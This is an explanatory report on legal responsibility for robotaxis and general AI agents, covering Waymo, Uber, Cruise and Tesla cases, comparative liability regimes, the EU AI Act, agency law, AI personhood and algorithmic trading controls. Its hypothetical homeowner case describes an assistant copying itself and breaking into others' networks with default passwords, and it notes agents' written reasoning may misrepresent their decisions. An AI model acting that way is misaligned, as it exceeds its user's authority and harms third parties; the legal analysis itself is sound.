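The missing fine may matter less than it seems, because a company can treat fines the size of a parking ticket as a cost of doing business. Waymo's parking tickets in San Francisco, which can be issued without a driver, average about $115 each. One stretch of road near Pier 39 accounted for 577 of them, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*. Most people would stop parking in the same place after far fewer tickets. In Austin, Waymo's cars received 64 fines for stopping in tow-away zones, according to Popa (2026), in *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin*. Waymo says it is working on the problem.

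Restricting a permit costs a company far more. But before 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it had done to just two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise. When Cruise's taxis blocked emergency crews in August 2023, officials did not want to close the whole service, so they persuaded the company to halve its fleet. The new regulations let the DMV order such a cut. It can also limit a company's cars to certain roads, hours or weather, or require a human on board.

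A fine still has the advantage of following automatically from the violation, whereas a permit restriction depends on officials who may be short of time or reluctant to disrupt a popular service. Under a California law signed in September 2026, a company can face a fine of up to $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks an ambulance, fire engine or police car for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*. The law takes effect in July 2028 and does not cover red lights.

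As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a count of the notices issued since July or an example of a permit restriction that resulted from one. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the police use the notices much, or whether companies change their software in response. The DMV should receive every notice, so it could publish monthly totals for each company and type of violation.

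### The freeway ban of November 2026

In November 2026, the DMV used its power over permits to ban Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, reported that the department considered the cars an "imminent hazard". According to the law firm Covington, such a hazard is one of the grounds on which the new regulations allow the DMV to act against a permit.

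Waymo linked the order to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). A week earlier, a video showed a Waymo car on Interstate 280 coming dangerously close to a highway patrol car trying to break up traffic. According to Maxwell, the Waymo car then appeared to try to pass the patrol cars and switched on its turn signal.

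Waymo responded by pausing freeway driving throughout the United States. It had allowed freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On 30 November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that the company had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand.

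The ban resembles a licence condition that keeps a human driver off motorways. It let the taxis keep working on city streets but removed them from the roads where they had made mistakes. A court could not have done this as quickly by fining a driver for each closed-lane violation.

The DMV's decision also came late. In June, Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis because some had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A regulator that kept a running count of construction-zone violations might have seen sooner that the problem was continuing. It is unclear whether police notices influenced the decision.

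### Tempe: the human was convicted

The best-known criminal case arose from a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Uber's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel, but investigators found that she had been looking down at her phone for much of the trip.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, also found several problems with the car and the company. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each change disrupted its prediction of her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving,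 and it had stopped sending a second employee on each trip.

The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted the driver, Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

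Vasquez neglected a duty that she clearly had, so her conviction was not absurd. But her case also shows how a moral crumple zone works in practice. She was much easier to convict than Uber would have been, because a camera had filmed her looking at a phone, while the decisions about braking and staffing were spread across the company and made over many months.

If a taxi had nobody at the wheel, a prosecutor would have no safety driver like Vasquez to charge, and would have to choose between charging the company, particular employees or nobody.

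### Cruise: the crime was the report

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 came closer to that situation. A human driver hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi with no one inside, and fled. The taxi braked but still struck her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi dragged her about 20 feet (six metres) as it tried to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition.

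A human who knowingly drove off with a person under the car would probably go to prison, but nobody brought charges against Cruise for the dragging. The company got into criminal trouble because it left the dragging out of a report to NHTSA, even though its employees knew about it.

In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to impede a federal investigation. The company admitted the conduct and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine and three years of supervision under a deferred prosecution agreement. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty.

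The DMV hurt the company much more by taking away its driverless permits, after claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash to state officials too. According to the California State Assembly briefing, Cruise had paused its video of the crash before the part that showed the dragging. Cruise never regained a driverless permit, and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the robotaxi service, which might still be in business if the company had told the truth about the crash.

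### Why a guilty mind is hard to find

Most serious crimes require both a harmful act and a guilty mind (*mens rea*). Depending on the offence, the prosecutor may have to prove that the accused intended the harm, knew about a danger or consciously ignored a risk. California's reckless driving offence, for example, requires "willful or wanton disregard". Software that misclassifies a red light in low sun and acts on the error does not show such disregard.

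A prosecutor could look for the guilty mind among the company's staff, but there may be no single person who knew enough to foresee the crash, even if the staff together did. For example, one engineer may have known that the cameras failed in low sun, and another that the taxis would drive west in the evening, while the manager who approved the software knew neither.

American courts commonly hold a company responsible for a crime that an employee commits while doing the company's work. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, a federal appeals court also allowed jurors to add together what different employees knew. This helps prosecutors prove offences that require only knowledge, but it helps much less with recklessness, because three people who each know one harmless fact have not consciously ignored a risk.

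Even when managers know about a danger, juries may hesitate to convict. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three teenagers died in a Pinto in 1978. The car's fuel tank could catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. The jury acquitted the company in 1980. The case showed that a prosecutor can put a manufacturer on trial for a deadly design, but few have done so since.

Crimes of negligence fit better, because prosecutors must show that someone failed to act as a careful person would have, not that they made a conscious choice. In Germany, prosecutors could charge an engineer who carelessly caused the cyclist's injury, but German criminal law does not apply to companies, which face only administrative fines. Britain has an offence of corporate manslaughter, based on gross failures in how senior managers organise a company's work, but it requires a death, so it would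 not cover a broken leg.

Prosecuting false reporting avoids nearly all of these difficulties. A report has an author, and emails and meeting notes can show what the author knew when writing it. Prosecutors in the Cruise case did not need a theory about what the taxi understood. Britain's information offences, which carry prison terms for managers, take the same approach.

To reach companies that are honest but careless, legislators could also make it an offence to run an automated fleet without taking reasonable precautions. British workplace safety law already works in much the same way, since an employer whose business exposes the public to risk commits an offence unless it proves that it did everything reasonably practicable to prevent that risk. Under a similar rule for driverless fleets, the court would examine how the company tested for low sun, and it would hardly matter who was driving.

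### Paying the cyclist first

The cyclist most urgently needs to know who will pay for her treatment and lost wages. In a country where compensation depends on a driver's carelessness, she could face years of litigation over software. Britain changed its law to prevent this before it had any driverless taxis.

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of an automated vehicle must pay when the vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. A cyclist who claims against an automated taxi's insurer has to show that the taxi was driving itself and caused her injury. She does not have to show that anybody was careless or that the software was defective. If she ignored a traffic signal, the court can reduce her compensation, as it would after an ordinary crash.

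The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, such as the company that wrote the software. An insurer is much better placed than a cyclist to pursue that claim, because it has lawyers and can spread the cost over many policies. It also has a reason to charge more for insuring badly designed vehicles.

The Act lets the insurer refuse to pay the insured person in some cases, such as when he tampered with the software or failed to install an update he knew was critical to safety. The insurer would still have to pay the cyclist, though it could recover the money from the insured person. These rules have been in force since 2021, but nobody has used them, because no vehicle in Britain yet counts as automated under the Act.

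Germany needed less new law because its rule that a vehicle's keeper is liable regardless of fault dates from 1909. The rule assumes that a person who puts a dangerous machine on the road for his own benefit should pay for the harm it does, so it covers a driverless taxi without a legal fiction. The main exception is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event such as a natural disaster, and a software error would not qualify.

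German law caps this liability. In 2017 legislators doubled the limits for automated driving, to €10 million for deaths and injuries in one accident and €2 million for property. Compensation for a broken leg would fall far below the cap, but claims might exceed it if a driverless lorry hit a full coach. The victims would then have to prove fault or a defect to recover the rest. Victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer.

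Japan's rule is stricter than ordinary negligence but less strict than Germany's rule. A party that operates a vehicle for its own benefit must pay for injuries unless it proves that it took care, that the victim or a third party was at fault, and that the vehicle had no defect. A taxi company could hardly prove that a car had no defect if the car had driven itself through a red light.

California has no similar rule. Covington explains that a manufacturer must show it can pay damages through insurance, a bond or its own funds. This ensures there is money to collect if the cyclist wins, but she must first prove negligence or a defect.

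### Software as a product in the European Union

In the second stage, when an insurer tries to recover from a manufacturer, the outcome may depend on whether software is a product. The European Union's 1985 product liability law left this uncertain. A new directive counts software as a product, whether it is built into a car or supplied separately, and counts its developer as a manufacturer. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026.

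An injured person still has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the cyclist presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The same presumption applies when an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage. Driving through a red light in ordinary traffic would probably count. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

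The directive also accounts for cars changing after they are sold. Under the old law, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. Under the directive, it cannot use this defence for a defect caused by a software update, or by the lack of an update needed for safety, if it controlled the updates. A major update may also make an older taxi count as a new product, which would bring it under the new rules.

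In an EU country, the cyclist could claim against both companies if one built the car and the other wrote the driving software, as with the Ford cars that use Wayve's system in London. She would not have to work out how they had divided the work. The directive does not cover accidents without a defect, such as a crash that no reasonable driving system could have avoided. The German keeper would still have to pay for those in most cases.

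### The Benavides verdict

The largest American award so far over a car's driving software came from a crash in which a human was legally driving. In April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, with his foot on the accelerator. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

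Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so McGee had to watch the road the whole time. He settled with the victims separately. They also sued Tesla, arguing that the company had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust the system too much. Tesla blamed McGee alone and pointed out that he had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator.

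In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said after the verdict that it would appeal, so the final amount may change.

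The jurors put most of the blame on the human driver, but they decided that a manufacturer can share responsibility when its design and marketing make a driver's carelessness more likely. They did not have to decide who was driving, so it is misleading to describe the case, as people sometimes do, as the first big verdict against a self-driving car. The verdict is a warning to companies that sell driver assistance, and it shows that the law can hold both the human and the manufacturer responsible.

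The verdict gives only indirect guidance about driverless taxis. Without a driver like McGee, who bore two-thirds of the fault, a company might have to pay a much larger share of the damages. But the case against Tesla depended heavily on what drivers believed about Autopilot, and a passenger's beliefs do not affect how a taxi drives, so the cyclist would have to base her claim on the driving itself.

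The case also shows why access to data matters. Tesla had said it could not find the crash data, but the plaintiffs' experts recovered it from the car's computer. Most injured people could not afford such experts, so a rule that presumes a defect when a company fails to disclose evidence may help them more than one large verdict.

### The same red light in six places

The table below applies each set of rules to the taxi that ran the red light and broke the cyclist's leg. It assumes that the British rules for automated vehicles are fully in force, that China adopts its draft unchanged, and that the taxi has whatever permit it needs.

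In Germany and Japan, officials would have trouble finding anyone to fine for the red light itself. The German rule applies to the person driving the vehicle, and a technical supervisor does not drive. An authority could still fine the keeper or the manufacturer for breaching its own duties, for example by neglecting maintenance. In Japan, the authorities can give the permit holder instructions or suspend its permit. This may be enough to make the taxis safer, even though nobody is blamed for the violation.

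The last column lists the driver's most important functions that the rules do not clearly assign to anyone. Neither Texas nor Britain has settled who must help the cyclist at the scene. In Britain, the licensed operator is the obvious candidate, and detailed regulations could give it this duty.

| Place | Who is cited for the red light | Who can be prosecuted | Who pays the cyclist | Function with no clear holder |
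|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | The authorisation holder | The company or its staff, if a human was criminally at fault | The company, if she proves negligence or a defect | Helping at the scene |
| California | The manufacturer, by a notice without a fine | The company or its staff, most easily for false reports | The company, if she proves negligence or a defect | Bearing a penalty for the violation |
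| Britain | The authorised self-driving entity, through regulatory sanctions | Either regulated company and its managers, for hiding safety information | The taxi's insurer, which can then recover from those responsible | Helping at the scene, until regulations assign it |
| Germany | Probably nobody, unless someone broke a separate duty | Individuals who were negligent, but not companies | The keeper, through its insurer, regardless of fault | Bearing the blame for the violation |
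| Japan | Nobody as driver, but the permit holder may face instructions or suspension | Staff who were negligent, or the permit holder for breaking permit rules | The taxi's operator, unless it proves that it took care, that someone else was at fault and that there was no defect | Bearing the blame for the violation |
| China (draft) | The manufacturer or importer | Unclear | Compulsory insurance first, with the rest unclear | Bearing criminal responsibility |

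## How far the road model fits AI agents in general

Each of the six legal systems just compared could hold someone responsible for at least part of what the taxi did, partly because the taxi was easy to keep track of. It had a number plate, did one job, and hit the cyclist at a particular junction. An AI agent that works through a computer may have no plate, no fixed job and no location.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case set in 2030. A homeowner's AI assistant offers to speed up her internet connection, and she taps "Yes". The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents built by other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells her that her network has been connecting through other people's networks, including a defence contractor's, by using default passwords. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody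 claims the one that authorised the connection.

Everyone knew which vehicle had run the red light in the taxi case, but investigators in the homeowner's case cannot tell which software acted or for whom.

### What made attribution work on the road

Seven conditions helped lawmakers assign responsibility for driverless vehicles. Most are missing for a general-purpose agent, though governments and companies could create some of them.

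| Condition | What it does on the road | General-purpose AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| A registered, visible object | Leads police and victims to an owner or company | Missing, but possible for agents that companies host |
| A bounded operating domain | Tells engineers and regulators what to test | Missing, unless the deployer restricts the agent |
| One activity with written rules | Shows whether the vehicle did something wrong | Missing, except within a particular job |
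| A human standard | Allows comparison with a careful driver | Available for ordinary tasks, weak for very fast or large-scale ones |
| Compulsory insurance | Pays the injured person | Missing, but possible for business uses |
| A record of when the system was active | Shows who or what was driving | Partly available, since agents can keep logs |
| A permit that can be withdrawn | Lets the state stop the vehicle | Mostly missing, and very hard to create for software that anyone can download |

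### Finding the agent

A number plate connects a car to a person or company. Arbel and colleagues call the equivalent for AI "thin" identification, and compare it to banks' checks on their customers. "Thick" identification means telling agents apart as separate actors with stable goals. Nobody needs to do this for cars, because a car remains one car, but an agent can copy itself, divide a task among the copies and then delete them. Kimi K2.5, a model released before their article appeared, can direct up to 100 sub-agents.

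A minimal form of identification seems achievable for AI agents. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes a proposal for identifiers that show when an agent is involved in an activity, along with logs and real-time monitoring. Banks and websites could then refuse to deal with agents that had no identifier. But people with bad intentions would be the least likely to use identifiers, and they would be hard to catch because an agent without one may look like an ordinary human customer, whereas a car without plates is easy to spot.

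Records are the most promising of the seven conditions, because software can log its own actions in more detail than a human employee would. But an agent's log would have to show more than a car's recorder does, including who gave the instruction, what the agent did, which other agents it called and what a human approved. The homeowner's log would show that she tapped "Yes", although she had no idea what she was agreeing to. Like the commuter who grabs the wheel just before a crash, she could get more blame than she deserves because hers was the last human action recorded.

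Kolt also warns that the reasoning an agent writes down may not reflect how it reached a decision. In the homeowner's case, several companies would each hold part of the record, so a law on logs would need to specify how long each must keep its part and who may see it.

### Judging what the agent did

Engineers can test a driverless taxi thoroughly because they know which streets it will use and in what weather. An agent with a web browser and its user's passwords can do much of what a person can do at a computer, but a business can narrow this range. If an agent handles only refunds of up to £50 and can access only order records, it has something close to an operational design domain, and a regulator could require the business to state and test those limits. The homeowner's assistant is harder to restrict because people buy it to do many different things.

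A traffic code also makes many violations easy to recognise, such as when a camera shows that a car ran a red light. But an AI agent might have to comply with contract law, privacy law and rules on computer access in one afternoon, and whether it broke them may depend on what somebody had authorised or what was reasonable.

Comparing an agent with a human works well for tasks that humans do at a similar speed, such as bookkeeping. It works less well where the harm comes from speed or scale. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when humans take them but harmful when AI systems do so at superhuman speed or scale. A person who books tables at three restaurants and cancels two is a minor nuisance. An agent that did this for a million users could ruin restaurants, even if no single booking fell below the standard of a considerate human.

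Kolt identifies another problem with the standard of care. Agency law expects more of specialists than of generalists, so courts might hold a specialised medical or legal agent to a higher standard than a general-purpose one. This seems fair, but it could discourage the richest developers from building specialised agents and leave the work to companies with fewer resources for safety.

### Paying for harm and stopping the agent

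None of the places discussed so far appears to have a general requirement to insure AI agents. A motor insurer knows roughly how many cars there are and how often they crash, and most claims are for injuries or damaged property. Nobody has a comparable count of agents, and the harm they do may be purely financial, a kind of loss that negligence law often does not compensate. Legislators could start by requiring insurance from businesses that use agents for a few listed purposes, so that insurers can build up a claims history.

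A permit could be enforced against a company that runs an agent on its own servers, because the company could switch the agent off for everyone. If a developer has published the model for anyone to download, the developer can't recall the copies. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) discusses regulating the specialised chips and data centres that advanced systems need, since these are much easier to find than copies of software. But such controls would not cover agents small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

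### Provider and deployer in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns roles regardless of whether an AI system resembles a person. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses it under its own authority. This division resembles the British one between the authorised self-driving entity and the licensed operator. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, takes over the provider's duties.

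The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and systems built into certain regulated products. The provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can do so effectively while it is in use, and can understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, disregard its output and stop it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, follow the provider's instructions, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

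The human overseer is much like Germany's technical supervisor, and either could end up supervising in name only. The Act sets no general limit on how many decisions one person may oversee, so a deployer could appoint a well-qualified overseer but give her more decisions than she has time to consider.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, described in Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), took effect six days earlier and postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The delay does not cover the transparency duty for systems that interact directly with people, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.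 An agent that phones a restaurant must therefore already make clear that it is an AI system, unless this is obvious.

The homeowner is not a deployer under the Act, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. Her assistant is probably not high-risk, since that depends mainly on the purpose the provider intends and not on everything the agent could do. Her case would therefore have a provider, but no deployer and no duty of human oversight.

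The Act also does not determine who compensates a victim. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for this, but announced its withdrawal in February 2025 (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Victims have to rely on national law and the new product liability rules.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence in a civil case that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

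The statute covers AI that influences physical environments, so it should apply to the taxi. Its operator could not escape liability by arguing that the software decided by itself to cross on red. This addresses the danger that a company might use a law naming the driving system as the operator as an excuse.

But the cyclist must still prove negligence or a defect, and California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which contains the new rule, lets defendants present evidence on causation and foreseeability. In the homeowner's case, a developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen what agents from several companies would do together. *AB 316* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection written while the bill was pending, warned that courts might struggle with foreseeability when AI systems behave unpredictably, and the bill left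 that question to them.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that developers should not escape negligence claims merely because the exact chain of events was new or obscure. This seems right, because a company that gives an agent tools for changing network settings can foresee that it might connect to somebody else's network, even if the company cannot predict how. The homeowner can argue much more plausibly that she could not have foreseen it. She needs that argument because the statute also applies to people who merely use AI, so she cannot blame the agent's autonomy either.

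### Objective standards for the companies behind AI

Legal scholars disagree about whether such rules are enough. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would put all the responsibility on the people and companies that design, offer and use AI. Because today's AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, a law that requires intention might let everyone off. Ayres and Balkin suggest two ways around this:

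- Courts could presume that a program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it did.
- Where a human would be liable only for acting knowingly or recklessly, courts could ask whether the company took reasonable care in designing, maintaining and using the program.

The second rule is stricter than the one for humans, and Ayres and Balkin defend the difference. The law often requires proof of a guilty mind because people who feared punishment for honest mistakes might stop speaking or acting freely, but a program has no such freedom to protect. If a chatbot invents crimes and attributes them to a politician, a court should treat it like a defective product and ask whether its designers had installed reasonable safeguards, rather than whether it knew the story was false, as the court would ask about a journalist.

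This would also mean that courts don't have to find a single employee of a company who had a guilty mind. *Operational Agency* (2026) has a similar aim but proposes a new legal fiction for tracing a system's conduct back to human fault.

The main difficulty is that "reasonable care" may mean little where nobody has established good practice. Jurors know how a careful driver approaches a junction, but few know how a careful company sets up seventeen cooperating agents. Ayres and Balkin propose that an AI company should have a defence in copyright cases if it has taken a series of reasonable precautions, such as filters that block copied text. A regulator could draw up a similar list for agents, such as limits on passwords and spending. The regulator would need to revise the list often, because companies would have little reason to go beyond it.

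### Agency law, with the user as principal

In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an agent can bind the principal by acting within the authority that the principal gave the agent or led others to believe the agent had. If AI systems counted as agents, their users would be the natural principals. Outsiders could then rely on what an agent did without investigating its private instructions.

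Kolt finds the concepts useful because they fit familiar problems. An agent may know things its principal does not, interpret an instruction too broadly, serve someone else's interests or pass the work to others. At least three of these happened when the homeowner tapped "Yes".

American law does not recognise software as an agent. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of the case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Kolt therefore uses agency law only as an "analytic lens". The practical result may be similar to treating software as an agent, since *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* expects courts to treat an AI system as the deployer's instrument and hold the deployer to what the system does.

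Critics think agency law would fail when people most need it. Simon Chesterman points out that a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's authority, and the worst cases will often involve something nobody authorised. Matthew Oliver adds that liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control the principal has, so a company could reduce its liability by supervising its AI less.

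Kolt shares the concern about incentives and suggests that courts instead consider how well each party could have prevented the harm and what resources it has to remedy it. He also draws on a rule that makes principals liable for carelessly selecting, training or supervising their agents. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder who leaves a whole company to AI agents with no human oversight. Under such a rule, the lack of oversight could make the founder liable rather than excuse him.

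Under Kolt's test, the homeowner would mostly not be held responsible, because they had no safety reports and could not change the software. Responsibility would fall instead on the companies that built the agents, just as it makes more sense to hold a self-driving car's manufacturer responsible than its private owner. This result is sensible, but it depends on who could have prevented the harm and hardly at all on who was the principal.

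### Duties for the system without personhood

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to treat AI agents as "legal actors" with duties of their own. A legal person has both rights and duties, but the law can assign one without the other. It protects young children while expecting little of them, and it could impose duties on an AI agent without giving it rights. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the historical precedent for duties without rights is slavery, and they reject it as a model.

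Their main argument is that an advanced agent can work out whether an action is illegal and refuse to take it. A knife cannot do this, but if it could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require that it do so. Companies should therefore design agents that obey the law even when their users tell them not to.

Many laws require a state of mind, which AI agents may not have. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts already infer people's intentions from outward evidence. A court might treat an agent as knowing any information it had received, and look at its written reasoning for signs of purpose. For many laws, the agent's state of mind may not matter. For example, an agent that never makes false statements to obtain money complies with a ban on making them fraudulently.

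A more serious worry is that giving the agent duties would distract from its makers' duties, since fining software serves no purpose. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that developers are creating and directing a new kind of actor and should be responsible for making it follow the law. They would consider a duty of reasonable care for developers, strict liability for deployers, and liability for people who knowingly use a lawless agent. Florida's deeming clause, by contrast, leaves open who is responsible for the system.

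*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that engineers cannot simply program a trained model to make illegal acts impossible, because its behaviour does not reduce to fixed rules. This rules out a guarantee, but the proposal can work without one. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest requiring agents to reach a minimum score on tests before high-stakes use, especially in government. They compare this to driving, which the law controls through licences and liability. As with vehicle approval, a fixed list of tests would not be enough.

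### Limited legal personality

The most ambitious option is to make some AI systems legal persons. Lawrence Solum's 1992 article *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* showed that whether to do so is several questions, because legal persons differ in their rights and duties. A company, for example, can own property but cannot vote. A legislature could likewise allow an AI system to hold money and be sued without giving it any other rights.

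In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they cause. The Commission did not propose this, and in 2020 the Parliament recommended that any new law start by clarifying that AI systems have no legal personality.

The Law Commission of England and Wales returned to the idea of AI legal personality in a 2025 discussion paper, *AI and the Law*. It called this a "potentially radical option" (quoted in Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?*, 2025) and made no specific proposals for reform. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports that the Commission was not convinced that any current system was advanced enough. The Commission did expect the option to receive more attention if the technology progressed quickly.

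Some American states have moved the other way. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also prevent AI systems from owning property or managing companies.

Legal personality is most useful where no human can be found. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that an owner or guardian can't be made responsible for an AI system that has no identifiable human sponsor. Arbel and colleagues are also concerned about cases in which a human exists but could not have prevented the harm. They propose an "A-corp", a registered company that humans own and AI agents run. An agent could sign contracts or spend money for the A-corp only with the company's secure digital certificate. If the A-corp had to pay damages, its agents would have less money and computing power for their goals, which would give them a reason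 to take care. This argument does not require AI to be conscious.

In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. For two thousand years, non-human legal persons such as companies and Hindu idols have acted through human officeholders, whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may act without such a human, and giving it legal status does not provide one.

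The A-corp partly meets this objection, because the law would require it to have identifiable human owners. But those owners might give it very little money, just as a British company might choose a poor subsidiary to answer for its vehicles, so the law would also need to protect victims by requiring minimum capital or insurance. It is also uncertain whether the threat of losing resources would deter AI agents. Arbel and colleagues expect badly run A-corps to go out of business and well-organised ones to survive, but there is no market of A-corps yet in which to test this.

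*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) concludes that attributing an AI system's conduct to people and companies achieves in practice what personhood is meant to achieve. The homeowner's case mostly supports this, since several companies built the agents and the investigators' problem was to find out which of them was responsible. The A-corp's certificate would help with that and does not depend on personhood. A legislature could require a certificate for every contract or payment an agent makes, and link it to an ordinary company as a number plate links a car to its keeper.

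## Trading, contracts and payments carried out by AI

Orders on stock exchanges have long carried something like a number plate, which general-purpose AI agents lack. A computer can send orders only through a firm with access to the exchange, and each order identifies that firm. Regulators therefore spent little time on who counts as the trader when no human is trading, and made the firm answer for every order without relying on a legal fiction.

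### Duties on firms that trade by algorithm

The main European rule is Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's 2014 directive on financial markets. As reproduced in *Authorisation and Operating Conditions for Investment Firms*, it requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have controls that keep its trading within limits and prevent erroneous orders. *General Organisational Requirements*, the British copy of the directive's more detailed technical standards, requires the firm to test an algorithm away from the live market and to have a person chosen by senior management authorise its use. The firm must also set limits, much like an operational design domain, on the price, value and number of its orders and on the number of markets it sends them to.

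The firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, which the standards call "kill functionality". It must also be able to shut the algorithm down without disrupting the market, just as a driverless taxi must be able to reach a minimal risk condition. Once a strategy has repeated its trades a set number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on.

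Many firms buy their trading algorithms from suppliers. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, says that such a firm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the rules. The firm can contract out work such as testing, but not its accountability, and it must be able to stop the trading without the supplier's consent.

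This is closer to Germany's rule for vehicle keepers than to Britain's authorised self-driving entity, which may be the company that wrote the software. In the terms of the EU AI Act, finance relies on the deployer. The advantage is that the regulator deals with a licensed firm that has capital, even if the supplier is abroad and unlicensed. But the firm may not understand what it has bought. The standards require it to have "sufficient knowledge" of the software, which may be hard for a small firm using a complicated AI model.

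ESMA also treats trading as algorithmic if a computer chose the price, timing or quantity, even if a trader approves each order before it goes out. A firm therefore cannot avoid the duties that come with algorithmic trading by arguing that a human is doing the trading. Those duties still apply to the firm's systems and do not shift to the trader, so she is less likely to become a moral crumple zone.

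ESMA expects firms to apply MiFID II and the standards to AI, even though they don't specifically address it. ESMA also warns that many small adjustments to a model could add up to a major change that nobody has tested.

The American equivalent is the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), requires a broker with access to an exchange to have controls that reject orders that exceed preset financial limits or look mistaken or duplicated. These controls must also cover customers who trade through the broker's access. The financial controls must stay under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", and the broker's chief executive must certify every year that the whole system complies.

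### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 a faulty program sent millions of orders that nobody at Knight wanted. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers |
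| 2005 | Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the code |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician installed new software on seven of eight servers and missed the last one, and nobody checked the work |
| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system began sending emails about a Power Peg error. It sent 97 before trading opened, but nobody acted on them |
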